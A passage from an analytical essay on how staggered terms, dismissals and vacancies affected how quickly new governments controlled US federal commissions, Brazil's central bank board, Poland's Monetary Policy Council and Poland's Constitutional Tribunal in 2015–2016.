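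These results count against the idea that staggered terms and party caps produce nonpartisan agencies, but they do not settle the matter. Only 24 percent of the executives contacted took part in 2014, and 11 percent in 2020. With just eleven major commissions, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. The full list of independent agencies includes Amtrak and the Postal Service, and its agencies combine the protective rules in different ways, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of staggering. Congress may also have chosen the commission form for subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and policy on those subjects might have swung even more under direct presidential control.

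A new president can also name a commission's chair, and so influence the commission before winning a majority on it. Chairs typically control the agenda and hire the staff, and at the SEC the head of enforcement reports to the chair alone, according to Feinstein and Zaring. After Joe Biden took office, the SEC's new chair, Allison Lee, reversed a 2017 change so that senior enforcement staff could open investigations without approval from above. Charlotte Burrows, Biden's chair at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, issued guidance on transgender employees' bathroom access. Republican commissioners objected that she had set policy without a vote.

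### The dismissals of 2025

Removal protection at the commissions rested on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid the president to dismiss commissioners over policy differences. The case arose after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who opposed his New Deal, for that reason. In 2020 the court refused to extend this protection to an agency with a single head, but kept it for multi-member commissions.

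Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed Democratic members of several commissions. The table shows when Republicans gained a majority of the sitting members at four commissions.

| Commission | Members on 20 January 2025 | Republican majority | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | The same day | Two Democrats had left |
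| Federal Trade Commission | 2 Republicans, 3 Democrats | 18 March 2025, after 57 days | One Democrat left and Trump dismissed two |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 2 Republicans, 3 Democrats | May 2025, after less than 4 months | Trump dismissed three Democrats |
| National Labor Relations Board | 1 Republican, 2 Democrats | December 2025, after 11 months | The Senate confirmed two Republicans |

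Trump's dismissals at the FTC gave Republicans a majority less than a month sooner than they would otherwise have had one. The chair, Lina Khan, had already left, and on 10 April the Senate confirmed a Republican to her seat, which would have given the party a three-to-two majority. Biden had appointed the other two Republicans to seats that the party cap barred Democrats from filling. Counting only Trump's own appointees would therefore have missed the change of control.

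The gain was larger at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where the first of the three Democrats' terms was due to end in October 2025. A judge reinstated all three in June, but the Supreme Court let Trump remove them again in July.

Two of the five seats on the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, were already empty when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January. He could have gained a majority by filling them, so the dismissal brought him no closer to one. It left the board with two members, one fewer than the law requires for a quorum, and the board could not decide cases for most of the year.

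Dismissing opponents had different effects at the FTC and the labor board because their quorum rules differ. The FTC needs only a majority of the commissioners then in office, so the remaining members gained control. The labor board needs three members however many seats are empty, so it lost its quorum and could not act.

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two FTC commissioners, sued over her dismissal, which came before her term was due to end in 2029. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but she was back for only a few days before the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. In June 2026 the court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Lisa Cook, by contrast, kept her Federal Reserve seat throughout her own case.

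The ruling saved Trump only weeks, but it matters more for future presidents. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will no longer has to wait for an opponent's term to end, and needs the Senate only to fill seats. The party cap does little to prevent this because it limits how many members one party may have but does not require the other party to have any. A president can therefore dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty.

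Before the ruling, Devins and Lewis called the stakes of the fight over independent agencies "fairly low" because presidents already got their way once they had a majority. The FTC's timetable partly supports this view. But under the old rules, the two Democrats would have stayed on to publish dissents and vote against the majority, and the labor board would have kept working.

### The Federal Election Commission

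The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns. It has six members with staggered six-year terms, no more than three of whom may come from one party, and it needs four votes for important decisions. No party can supply four votes alone, however long it holds the presidency, which is why *Not So Independent Agencies* left the FEC out of its figures on majorities. Each party normally has the three votes needed to block a decision, and the commission has a long record of partisan deadlock.

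The FEC has a holdover rule, and its members have averaged 7.7 years in office, the longest of the eleven commissions that Feinstein and Zaring studied. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, was still serving in early 2025, although her term had ended in 2007. Holdover has kept the commission running through disputes over appointments, but it doesn't fill seats when members leave. At the end of 2007, two members were serving in expired terms, three had temporary appointments and one seat was empty. The Senate could not agree on a package of nominees, and the FEC went without a quorum for the first half of 2008.

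The current gap has lasted much longer. Two Republicans resigned in early 2025, and Trump dismissed Weintraub. By the end of April three members remained, one short of a quorum. In October another Republican, Trey Trainor, left to run for Congress, and since then the commission has had two members, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

Weintraub's dismissal explains only part of this. If she had stayed, the FEC would have had four members until Trainor left and three afterwards, so it would have lost its quorum about five months later than it did. The rest of the time without a quorum resulted from the Republican departures and the failure to replace anyone. Trump did not nominate new members until February 2026, ten months after the quorum lapsed, and the nominations made little progress until after the midterm elections, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees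 Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. Republicans held both the White House and the Senate throughout, so they could have restored the quorum sooner. It is harder to establish whether they delayed on purpose.

Nobody captured the FEC. Democrats held every occupied seat under a Republican president but still could not open a case. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that, ahead of what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record, staff were still publishing campaign finance reports and flagging excessive contributions, but the commission could not penalise anyone. It has more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters, and roughly a third are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The commission's inability to act on those cases benefits whoever broke the rules, regardless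 of party.

On 7 December 2026 the FEC still had no quorum. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Former Republican commissioners had urged the Senate majority leader to act before Democrats took control in January, warning that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

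Confirming both would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats, exactly the four members it needs for a quorum. Any decision that takes four votes would then have to be unanimous, so one member could block it instead of the three needed on a full commission. If any of the four resigned or Trump dismissed one, the commission would lose its quorum again, and a Democratic Senate would decide whether to confirm a replacement.

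## Central bank boards in Brazil and Poland

At the American boards, resignations, dismissals and slow confirmations made the actual delay differ from the scheduled one. At Brazil's central bank, the two matched. A 2021 law offset the board's four-year terms from the president's, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva waited 24 months for a majority. In Poland, members of the rate-setting council serve six years, but most of their terms end together, and the government that took office in November 2015 had a majority in less than four months.

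### Brazil's schedule

Until 2021 a Brazilian president could dismiss the central bank's leaders at will. Complementary Law 179, which President Jair Bolsonaro signed that February, gave the governor and eight directors fixed four-year terms. These nine officials make up the Monetary Policy Committee, or Copom, which sets the benchmark interest rate, the Selic. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

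The law, whose text appears in Congresso em Foco's *Bolsonaro sanciona autonomia do Banco Central com vetos* (2021), ties the start of each board term to the president's term. Two directors start on 1 March of a president's first year and two more on 1 January of the second. The governor and another two directors start on 1 January of the third year, and the last two directors a year later. A president who starts with no allies on the board therefore has four of the nine seats after a year and gets three more on a single day halfway through the presidential term.

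That makes the scheduled delay 24 months, in the middle of the 21 to 27 months that evenly spaced terms would give. The delay depends heavily on the fifth seat. If the drafters had scheduled one of the three midterm seats a year earlier, the delay would have been 12 months.

The calendar repeats, so every president who serves four years fills all nine seats and leaves that board to the successor. Rafael (2021), in *Brazil's Central Bank now an autonomous institution*, noted that a president might have to work with a predecessor's appointees for three years. Only the last two of those appointees stay that long, and the president's own appointees can outvote the holdovers after two years.

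Brazil's president can reappoint board members for a second consecutive term, so they still have a reason to please him. They stay in office until a successor takes over. The president can dismiss them for incapacitating illness, for certain convictions, or for repeatedly failing to meet the bank's objectives. In the last case, the National Monetary Council, which sets the bank's targets, must propose the dismissal, and an absolute majority of the Senate must approve it.

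The law that gave Brazil's central bank board fixed terms mostly reduced the power of Bolsonaro's successor, though Bolsonaro said after signing it that "giving up power is a sign of greatness and democracy." People already in office could take up the new terms without another Senate vote, and Bolsonaro's governor, Roberto Campos Neto, got a term that ran until the end of 2024, two years beyond Bolsonaro's own. Lula's Workers' Party challenged the law in court and lost.

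### Lula's 24 months

Lula took office on 1 January 2023. The table follows the seats as the terms ended.

| Terms ended | Who left | Lula's appointees once he had filled the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | Two directors | 2 of 9 |
| 31 December 2023 | Two directors | 4 of 9 |
| 31 December 2024 | Governor Campos Neto and two directors | 7 of 9 |
| 31 December 2025 | Two directors | 7 of 7, with two seats empty |

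Lula's first four directors were Gabriel Galípolo, Ailton de Aquino, Paulo Picchetti and Rodrigo Teixeira. On 1 January 2025 Galípolo replaced Campos Neto as governor, Nilton David took Galípolo's old seat, and Izabela Correa and Gilneu Vivan also joined as directors. Congresso em Foco (2025) listed seven committee members as appointed by Lula and two by Bolsonaro. Lula's appointees went from four seats to seven that day, so he never had a bare majority that one resignation could have undone.

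### What his appointees did with the majority

If appointees simply voted as the president wished, the committee should have started cutting rates in January 2025. Lula had complained about high rates throughout Campos Neto's last two years. In May 2024, all four of Lula's appointees voted for a larger cut than the five Bolsonaro appointees would accept, as one would expect from a board on its way to capture. Investors worried about capture too, according to Reuters' *Lula's embrace of new Brazil central banker has markets wary* (2024). Galípolo had been Lula's deputy finance minister, and Lula had called him "a golden boy".

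At the monetary policy committee's first meeting with a majority of Lula appointees, on 29 January 2025, all nine members voted to raise the Selic rate by one percentage point to 13.25%. The Banco Central do Brasil's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2025) also announced another rise of the same size for the next meeting.

This vote is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. In December 2024 the committee had raised the rate by a point, to 12.25%, and announced further one-point rises for January and March. Bolsonaro's appointees still held five seats in December, although that decision was unanimous, like every one since May. Abandoning the plan a month later, with the currency near its all-time low, would have been damaging. Alexandre Schwartsman, a former director of the bank, told Reuters that the real test would come after March.

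The two promised rises would have taken the Selic to 14.25%. By June 2025 it stood at 15%, the highest in almost twenty years, and the committee kept it there until March 2026 (Graciani, 2026, *Copom mantém a taxa Selic em 13,75% ao ano*). Lula's appointees had raised the rate further than the plan they inherited, then held it there against his wishes.

From January 2026, every sitting member of the committee was a Lula appointee, and Lula faced an election that October. The committee cut rates five times between March and September, but only by a quarter of a percentage point each time, to 13.75%. One of Lula's ministers, Guilherme Boulos, called this a "tortoise's pace". According to a Brazilian news report cited by Kramer (2026), in *Lula classifica Galípolo como sua maior "traição" na política*, Lula told associates that Galípolo's "betrayal" was worse than that of a former finance minister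 who had accused Lula of taking bribes. Lula denied this at a dinner with bankers and business leaders, and said he would respect the governor's term.

On 4 November, at its first meeting after the election, the committee stopped cutting the Selic rate. The vote was again unanimous (Abrão 2026, *Copom interrompe ciclo de cortes e mantém Selic em 13,75%*). In the minutes, members warned about pressure from the state of public finances and from the end of the six-day working week (Andrade 2026, *O alerta do Copom a Lula sobre o risco fiscal*).

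Lula's appointees have held a majority on the central bank's board for almost two years, but he has not gotten the interest rates he asked for. The number of seats they held and the May 2024 vote would both have been poor predictors of the bank's policy.

It is harder to say how much of this the fixed terms explain, because governors without them seem to have differed in how well they resisted political pressure. Henrique Meirelles ran a tight monetary policy as governor during Lula's first two presidencies, from 2003 to 2010, although Lula could have dismissed him at any time. The governor under the next Workers' Party president, Dilma Rousseff, had no more legal protection. The committee cut rates to a record low in 2012 and kept them there while inflation moved away from its target, and many economists accused the governor of giving in to Rousseff.

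Financial markets also push members towards caution. Worry about government spending drove the currency to its low in December 2024, and the stock market fell almost 14% on the day after Lula's re-election. A governor who fears such reactions may keep rates high with or without a fixed term. The law's clearest effect was that Lula could criticise Galípolo but could not replace him without persuading the Senate that the bank was failing.

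In September, Lula complained that the bank's autonomy limits an elected president's ability to carry out the programme voters chose. His complaint is accurate and is the plainest form of the democratic objection, though he had chosen the officials who were limiting him.

### Lula's re-election and the 2027 vacancies

Lula won the runoff on 25 October 2026 with 51.79% of the valid votes, against 48.21% for Bolsonaro's son Flávio, according to the official count in Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro asked for the result to be annulled. Lula's new term starts on 5 January 2027, and Galípolo's runs until 31 December 2028, just under two years into it. After the election, Galípolo denied being a candidate for finance minister, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Galípolo nega ser cotado para ministro da Fazenda*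 (2026).

The offset would have mattered more if Lula had lost. Flávio Bolsonaro would have spent half his term with a governor Lula had chosen. But he might not have waited 24 months for a majority, because Lula had left two seats empty since January 2026. The holdover rule would have let the two outgoing directors stay until Lula replaced them, but they left and other directors took over their work. If Bolsonaro had inherited both seats, he could have had four appointees by March 2027 and six by January 2028, halving the delay that protected Lula's appointees.

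Lula can make six nominations by the end of 2027. *Seis novas indicações de Lula ao BC podem mudar política de juros* (Amantéa, 2026) lists two empty seats, two terms that end in February 2027 and two that end that December. Only Galípolo, Correa and Vivan would remain from the present committee, and Amantéa suggests that Galípolo could be isolated in his last year.

The committee will face a harder test than it has so far, because Lula will choose these six after seeing how his first appointees voted. Some of the directors whose terms are ending may also hope for a second. The Senate is the main remaining check. Its new members take their seats in February, and government supporters expect a more right-wing Congress to make approvals harder, according to Correio do Povo's *Senado vê tempo hábil para votar indicações ao BC*. On 1 December Galípolo said that the bank's independence had passed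 its tests and was consolidated (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Central Bank Chief Defends Autonomy*, 2026). That seems early, with two-thirds of the board about to come up for appointment.

### Poland's council and its three appointing authorities

Poland's Monetary Policy Council has ten members. The governor of the central bank, Narodowy Bank Polski (NBP), chairs it. The president, the Sejm (the lower house of parliament) and the Senate each choose three of the other nine for six-year terms, according to NBP's *Monetary Policy Council*. The governor, whom the president nominates and the Sejm must approve, also serves six years.

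Poland's Monetary Policy Council looks harder to take over than Brazil's board because its terms are 50% longer and no single authority can choose a majority. Its weakness is that most terms expire at about the same time. All the first members started in February 1998, and NBP's *Composition of the Monetary Policy Council* shows most seats changing hands together in 2004, 2010, 2016 and 2022.

In October 2015 the conservative party Law and Justice won majorities in the Sejm and the Senate. Its candidate, Andrzej Duda, had become president that summer. The new government took office in mid-November, when eight of the council's ten members had about three months left to serve. The table, based mainly on Obserwator Finansowy, lists the appointments that followed.

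| Date in 2016 | Who appointed | New members | New members so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Senate | Marek Chrzanowski, Eugeniusz Gatnar, Jerzy Kropiwnicki | 3 of 10 |
| Late January | Sejm | Grażyna Ancyparowicz, Eryk Łon | 5 of 10 |
| 17 February | President Duda | Łukasz Hardt, Kamil Zubelewicz | 7 of 10 |
| 18 March | Sejm | Jerzy Żyżyński | 8 of 10 |
| 10 June | Sejm, on Duda's nomination | Adam Glapiński, as governor | 9 of 10 |

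The three authorities chose seven new members in five weeks, and all seven attended the council's meeting on 10 March. According to NBP's records, all eight ordinary members who had joined in 2010 and were still serving left in 2016. Law and Justice was then fighting over Constitutional Tribunal judges chosen just before the election, but at the council it only had to fill seats as they fell vacant.

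If the ten terms had ended at even intervals, a party starting with no allies would have needed between 36 and 43 months to choose six members. Cohort expiry therefore saved Law and Justice at least 32 months. (The party did not quite start from zero, since two of the departing members owed their seats to the late president Lech Kaczyński, one of its founders.)

Splitting appointments among three authorities added nothing to the delay, because Law and Justice controlled all three. If the opposition had held the Senate in 2016, Law and Justice would have had five members by 18 March, three from the Sejm and two from the president, and a sixth when Glapiński became governor in June. The wait would have grown from under four months to about seven. If the opposition had held the presidency instead, the Sejm and the Senate could still have supplied six members by 18 March. Each authority fills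 three seats, so any two can choose a majority of the council, and the division stops a takeover only if the government's opponents hold at least two of the three.

Opposition parties won control of Poland's Senate in 2019, and in 2022 the Senate appointed Ludwik Kotecki, Przemysław Litwiniuk and Joanna Tyrowicz to the central bank's Monetary Policy Council. The governing party, Law and Justice, still controlled the other appointments.

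### Rates after the 2016 turnover

Days before the election, Henryk Kowalczyk, who was responsible for Law and Justice's economic programme, said of interest rates, "Clearly there should be a decrease." He also confirmed that candidates' views on rate cuts would affect their selection for the new council. Traders raised their bets on an early cut, according to Gulf Times' *Changes at Poland's central bank boosts rate cut wagers*.

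The council kept the rate at 1.5% in February and March instead of cutting it. Only two of the eight new members, Łon and Żyżyński, had spoken in favour of lower rates, and even Żyżyński listed arguments against them. The rate was still 1.5% in December 2019, when Reuters' *Poland's president appoints new central bank policymaker* (2019) described a period of unprecedented stability.

The Polish case is weaker evidence of independence than the Brazilian one. The Polish economy was growing well, and the government was about to boost demand with a large new family benefit, so it had less reason to press for cuts once in power. But Lula kept demanding lower rates while his appointees refused. The Polish council's later record is also more mixed. In September 2023, five weeks before a parliamentary election, it cut rates by 0.75 percentage points while inflation was around 10%, and critics accused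 it of helping the government.

### The government that got no seats

Law and Justice lost that election, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023. In 2022 the Sejm had given Glapiński a second term, which runs until mid-2028. That is four and a half years after the coalition took office and later than the next parliamentary election, due in 2027. The other members who joined in 2022 also have terms until 2028.

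Council members' six-year terms expire together, and parliaments last four years, so the terms expire during two of every three parliaments. Law and Justice governed for two consecutive parliaments, and a cohort's terms expired in each. No cohort's terms expire during the current parliament, in which Tusk's coalition controls both the Sejm and the Senate. If the terms had been evenly staggered, those two chambers would have filled four of their six seats between the 2023 and 2027 elections. The coalition would still have lacked a majority on the council, but the voters' decision to change the government would also have changed part of the council's membership.

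One seat is on a different schedule because Zyta Gilowska resigned from the council in 2013 and her replacement, Jerzy Osiatyński, received a full six-year term instead of the rest of hers. Giving replacements full terms gradually staggers the seats, whereas the Federal Reserve's rule, under which a replacement only finishes the unexpired term, would have kept the Polish seats expiring together. Law and Justice could fill every ordinary seat except Osiatyński's in 2016, and Duda had to wait until December 2019 to give that one to a former adviser.

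The seat came up again in December 2025, the only scheduled vacancy during Tusk's parliament. But the president fills that seat, and by then the president was Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed. He appointed Marcin Zarzecki (PAP, *Polish president appoints member of Monetary Policy Council*, 2025).

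## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and the judges chosen before the 2015 election

Law and Justice could fill the Monetary Policy Council's seats as they fell vacant, but at the Constitutional Tribunal the outgoing majority, led by Civic Platform, filled five seats just before the October 2015 election. The next parliament had the right to fill two of those seats. Law and Justice rejected all five judges and elected five of its own, and by late February 2017 it had chosen eight of the court's fifteen judges. If the three judges with a valid claim to their seats had served, the party would not have chosen a majority of the court until December 2019, and it would have had to win a second election first.

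### Fifteen seats, five of them in one month

Under the 1997 constitution, the Sejm chooses the Tribunal's fifteen judges individually, each for a single nine-year term. An absolute majority of the votes is enough, so a governing party with a Sejm majority needs no opposition votes. A new judge then takes an oath before the president of Poland, a step set out in the statute on the Tribunal but not in the constitution.

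The Constitutional Tribunal (2015) explained in K 34/15, its judgment of 3 December 2015, that nine-year terms result in judges chosen by two or even three successive parliaments sitting together. If vacancies were evenly spaced, one seat would open about every seven months, and a new government would need between 4.2 and 4.8 years to choose eight of the fifteen judges. A Sejm lasts four years, so a party would normally have to win two elections to choose that many.

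The constitution does not require vacancies to be spaced out, though. The Sejm had elected five judges in late 2006, and their terms ended in 2015: three on 6 November, one on 2 December and one on 8 December. Poles elected a new Sejm on 25 October, and it first met on 12 November. A third of the court's seats therefore became vacant within about a month, during which the new parliament replaced the old one.

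No holdover rule let judges stay until their successors took office. Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed (2016) note in *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015* that in five of eight rounds of judicial elections between 2006 and 2010, the new judge took the oath only after the old one had left. Short vacancies were normal, and until 2015 nobody had used them to decide who controlled the court.

### Article 137

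The law at the centre of the dispute began as an attempt to make the selection of Tribunal judges less political. In July 2013 President Bronisław Komorowski, from Civic Platform, sent the Sejm a bill based on the work of a team led by the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński. The bill would have let courts, bar associations and law faculties propose candidates, and made members of parliament wait four years before joining the Tribunal. In committee, deputies removed the provision for outside proposals, arguing that the constitution left nominations to them.

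On 12 May 2015, at the committee's last session on the bill, the Civic Platform deputy Robert Kropiwnicki proposed the provision that became Article 137. The Act generally required nominations at least three months before a judge's term ended, but for every term ending in 2015, Article 137 set the deadline at thirty days after the Act came into force. Parliament finished work on the Act on 25 June and it took effect on 30 August, so nominations closed at the end of September. The outgoing Sejm could then vote on all five seats at its last session.

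Kropiwnicki said he wanted to keep the court working. He argued that a new parliament would first choose its officers and form a government, and might not elect judges until February or March. His worry was reasonable for the three November seats, but it was a poor reason to fill the two December ones, because with three replacements the court would have had thirteen judges in mid-December and needed only nine for a full bench. The timing also looked bad, because Komorowski had come second in the first round of the presidential election two days earlier. He lost the runoff to Duda on 24 May.

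The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that later published the study by Szuleka and colleagues, warned senators in June that Article 137 would let the Sejm fill two seats that belonged to the next Sejm, but the Senate did not change the provision.

On 8 October, seventeen days before the election, the Sejm elected all five judges. Roman Hauser, Andrzej Jakubecki and Krzysztof Ślebzak were to take the November seats, and Bronisław Sitek and Andrzej Sokala the December ones. Three civic groups had invited the candidates to a public debate, but no candidate attended.

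### The refused oaths

Duda, who had become president in August, did not swear in any of the five judges. On 11 November he told Polish Radio that the Sejm had elected them "at the very last minute, by force". By then the three November seats had been open for only four days, and the new Sejm was to meet the next day.

Two days before the election, Law and Justice deputies had already asked the Tribunal to strike down Article 137, and the Tribunal planned to hear that part of the case on 25 November. The party then won 37.58% of the vote and 235 of the Sejm's 460 seats, as Łętowska and Wiewiórowska Domagalska record in *A “good” Change in the Polish Constitutional Tribunal?*. On 10 November it withdrew the application. A week later Civic Platform deputies filed much the same one, asking the Tribunal to review a law their own party had passed.

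The new majority's deputies submitted a bill on 13 November. The Sejm passed it on 19 November, and the next day the Senate approved it and Duda signed it. The law reopened nominations for all five seats and made a judge's term start only when the judge took the oath. It also ended the terms of the Tribunal's president and vice-president three months after the law took effect.

On 25 November, the day the Tribunal would have heard Law and Justice's own case, the Sejm adopted five resolutions declaring that the October elections of judges had no legal force. Stanisław Piotrowicz, the party's spokesman on the matter, called this restoring the constitutional order, but he also told deputies that Civic Platform had meant the Tribunal to block the country's reforms, and said, "We cannot allow that."

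In *Midnight Judges*, published on Verfassungsblog on 23 November, the legal scholar Anna Śledzińska-Simon criticised both sides. She compared the October vote with President John Adams's last-minute appointments of 1801, which led to the US Supreme Court case *Marbury v. Madison*. She also thought Duda was breaking the law by refusing to swear in the judges, and predicted that two successive parliaments would soon have chosen more judges than there were seats.

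On 30 November the Tribunal asked the Sejm not to elect any judges until the Tribunal ruled on 3 December. The legal basis for this request was doubtful, since the Act did not expressly provide for such orders in cases of this kind. The Sejm ignored the request and on 2 December elected Lech Morawski, Henryk Cioch and Mariusz Muszyński to the November seats, and Piotr Pszczółkowski and Julia Przyłębska to the December ones. Pszczółkowski was a sitting deputy and Cioch a sitting senator, so the 2013 draft would have barred both.

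Duda swore in four of the five judges during the night of 2 to 3 December, a few hours before the Tribunal's hearing. He swore in Przyłębska early on 9 December, the day after her predecessor's term ended. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021) and the calendar in Szuleka and colleagues both give these dates, although some accounts incorrectly describe Duda swearing in all five at once after the vote. The three judges elected to the seats of Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak therefore took their oaths shortly before the Tribunal ruled.

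### What the Tribunal decided

Five judges heard K 34/15 on 3 December. Rzepliński and the vice-president, Stanisław Biernat, did not sit on the panel; both had taken part in the parliamentary work on the Act. The main question was which Sejm may fill a seat. Under the constitution, "the Sejm" chooses the judges, and the Tribunal took this to mean the Sejm in office when the seat falls vacant. Otherwise, it reasoned, a majority could also fill seats due to open years later.

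Under this rule, the old Sejm could fill three of the five seats, because those terms had ended while it was still sitting. Article 137 was therefore valid for those three seats but unconstitutional for the other two, where the terms ended under the new Sejm. The drafters could have foreseen the problem with these two seats, which opened in December, because the old Sejm could not have lasted beyond 30 November even with the latest permissible election date.

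The judges also rejected the argument that a new law made special arrangements unavoidable. The Sejm had received the bill in July 2013 and could have postponed the new rules until after 2015. Under the old rules, nominations for the November seats were due thirty days before the terms ended, on 7 October, the day before the Sejm voted. Civic Platform could probably have elected its three judges without Article 137.

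The Tribunal held that the president must accept a new judge's oath "forthwith" and has no power to refuse. A person whom the Sejm has elected is already a judge but cannot hear cases before taking the oath, much as a newly elected deputy must take an oath before voting. The president may wait briefly in extreme cases, for instance if the Sejm never validly adopted a resolution or a serious personal obstacle comes to light after the vote. Doubts about the law behind an election do not justify waiting, and a president who has them should ask the Tribunal to review the law.

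The judgment found no obstacle to swearing in Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak. The procedure for Sitek and Sokala had to stop, and the new Sejm had to elect two judges in their place. The Tribunal gave the resolutions of 25 November no legal effect. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the ruling, they were a statement of political position and a non-binding request to the president.

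Six days later, in K 35/15, the Constitutional Tribunal (2015) ruled on the November law. It held that the new Sejm could use the reopened nominations to fill the two December seats but not the three November ones. Those three already had holders, so electing more judges to them would have brought the court to eighteen. The Tribunal also struck down the provisions that ended its president's and vice-president's terms early and started a judge's term at the oath. A term starts when the Sejm elects the judge or when the seat becomes free, whichever is later. If it started at the oath, Poland's president could delay it by not swearing the judge in.

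In the same case, the empty seats limited what the court could do. The judges found that the Sejm had broken its own rules of procedure on a considerable scale in passing the November law, and suggested that this might justify striking down the whole law. But that would have meant departing from a full-bench precedent, which only another full bench could do. A full bench needed nine judges, and only eight of the ten available remained after Rzepliński and Biernat withdrew from the case. The Tribunal therefore upheld the way the Sejm had passed the law. If the three October judges had been sworn in, there would have been enough judges for a full bench.

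The government did not publish the judgment in K 34/15 until 16 December. The head of the prime minister's office had argued that five judges were too few to decide the case. President Duda never swore in Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak.

### Law and Justice's case

*The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by Kida and Romanowski, defends the December elections of judges at length. The account is openly partisan, and Marcin Romanowski was later a deputy justice minister in a Law and Justice government, but its legal argument is serious.

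Civic Platform, which led the outgoing majority, had lost the presidency and expected to lose the Sejm when it changed the rules a few months before the election and tried to fill a third of the court for nine years. Kida and Romanowski say that liberal and left-wing majorities had chosen all ten remaining judges, so the plan would have given one camp every seat. This is a slight overstatement, because one of the ten, Mirosław Granat, joined in April 2007 under an earlier government led by Law and Justice. But even nine or ten allies out of fifteen were a comfortable majority, so the party had little excuse for taking two seats that were not its to fill. Muszyński, whose own seat on the court is disputed, complains in *Anatomy of the Plot* that the debate has concentrated on what the new Sejm did. His complaint is fair with regard to the two seats that fell vacant in December.

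Overreach on two seats does not by itself invalidate the elections to the other three. For those, the party relies on "discontinuation", a Polish parliamentary custom under which unfinished business lapses when a Sejm's term ends. It argues that appointing a judge requires a nomination, a vote and an oath, and that because the October judges had not taken the oath when the old Sejm's term ended on 11 November, the procedure lapsed and the new Sejm had to start again.

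Kida and Romanowski argue that only the oath can complete a judge's appointment. The Act allowed the Sejm to elect a successor before the sitting judge left, so if the vote alone made someone a judge, the court would have had twenty judges in October 2015, when the constitution allows fifteen. But under the rule in K 35/15, a successor's term does not start until the seat is free, so early elections do not put the court over the limit. The rule also matched earlier practice. According to the Constitutional Tribunal, judges elected in 2006 waited some weeks to take the oath, and this did not delay the end of their terms in 2015.

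Kida and Romanowski raise a further objection themselves, that by 8 October the Sejm had finished its part and only the president's remained. They reply that discontinuation can apply beyond parliament. For example, a bill lapses if the president vetoes it and the Sejm's term ends before another vote.

The comparison with a vetoed bill is weak. The constitution lets the president veto a bill, which the Sejm must then vote on again, but gives him no part in choosing the Tribunal's judges. The Sejm had finished voting on the judges in October, and the procedure was incomplete only because Duda had not sworn them in. The three seats became free on 7 November and the new Sejm met on the 12th, so he had to wait only five days. If that were enough to undo the Sejm's choice, any president could pass a vacancy from the last weeks of one parliament to the next.

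The party's defenders argue that the president had to be able to delay an oath because nobody else could examine a defective election. They have a point about the gap in Polish law, because on 7 January 2016 the Tribunal itself declined to review the Sejm's resolutions on individual judges, holding that its powers covered only general rules. They also cite a 2006 precedent, in which the president delayed the oath of Lidia Bagińska, a newly elected judge, over doubts about her earlier work as a receiver. She eventually took the oath and then resigned, so her case supports a delay over a personal matter, which K 34/15 allows, but not a permanent refusal. Duda could also have resolved his doubts about the law through his party's own challenge, which was due for a hearing within weeks when the party withdrew it.

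The binding part of K 34/15 dealt with the statute. The statement that the three judges had been validly elected appeared only in the reasons, which Kida and Romanowski say do not bind anyone. They add that in December the new Sejm relied on the constitution and its own amended rules, not on provisions that the Tribunal struck down. Their view of the reasons has support in Polish case law. But the Tribunal also held, in the binding part, that Article 137 was valid for the three November seats and that the president must take an elected judge's oath without delay. If Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak already held those seats, it makes no difference which rules the Sejm used to fill them again.

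The party's best argument about the three seats concerns timing. On 8 October nobody knew when the new Sejm would meet. Duda could have called it for as early as 26 October, the day after the election, and then the terms of all five outgoing judges would have ended under the new Sejm. The published reasoning in K 34/15 considers only how late the old Sejm's term could have ended, not how early. The October elections to the three November seats were thus valid only because of a date the president had not yet chosen. But on 5 November he chose 12 November, which left those vacancies to the old Sejm. The party has little ground to complain about the date, since its own president set it.

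Law and Justice was right about two of the five seats, and the Tribunal agreed in K 34/15. Its argument about the other three depends on letting the president rely on a defect he created himself. The European Court of Human Rights likewise referred in its 2021 judgment to "grave irregularities" in the election of a judge to one of those three seats.

### From ten judges to a new majority

Rzepliński followed the judgment in K 34/15 and began assigning cases to Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska on 12 January 2016. Morawski, Cioch and Muszyński received offices and salaries but no cases. The Tribunal's judgment of 9 March lists twelve judges, ten elected by earlier parliaments plus Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska (Constitutional Tribunal, 2016). Meanwhile, parliament was trying to control the court by other means, including a law that required thirteen judges for most cases, one more than Rzepliński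 recognised.

| Date | What changed | Judges hearing cases | Chosen by the new Sejm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2015 | All five old terms have ended | 10 | 0 |
| 12 January 2016 | Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska receive cases | 12 | 2 |
| Late April 2016 | Zbigniew Jędrzejewski replaces Granat | 12 | 3 |
| 19–21 December 2016 | Michał Warciński replaces Rzepliński; the three disputed judges join | 15 | 7 |
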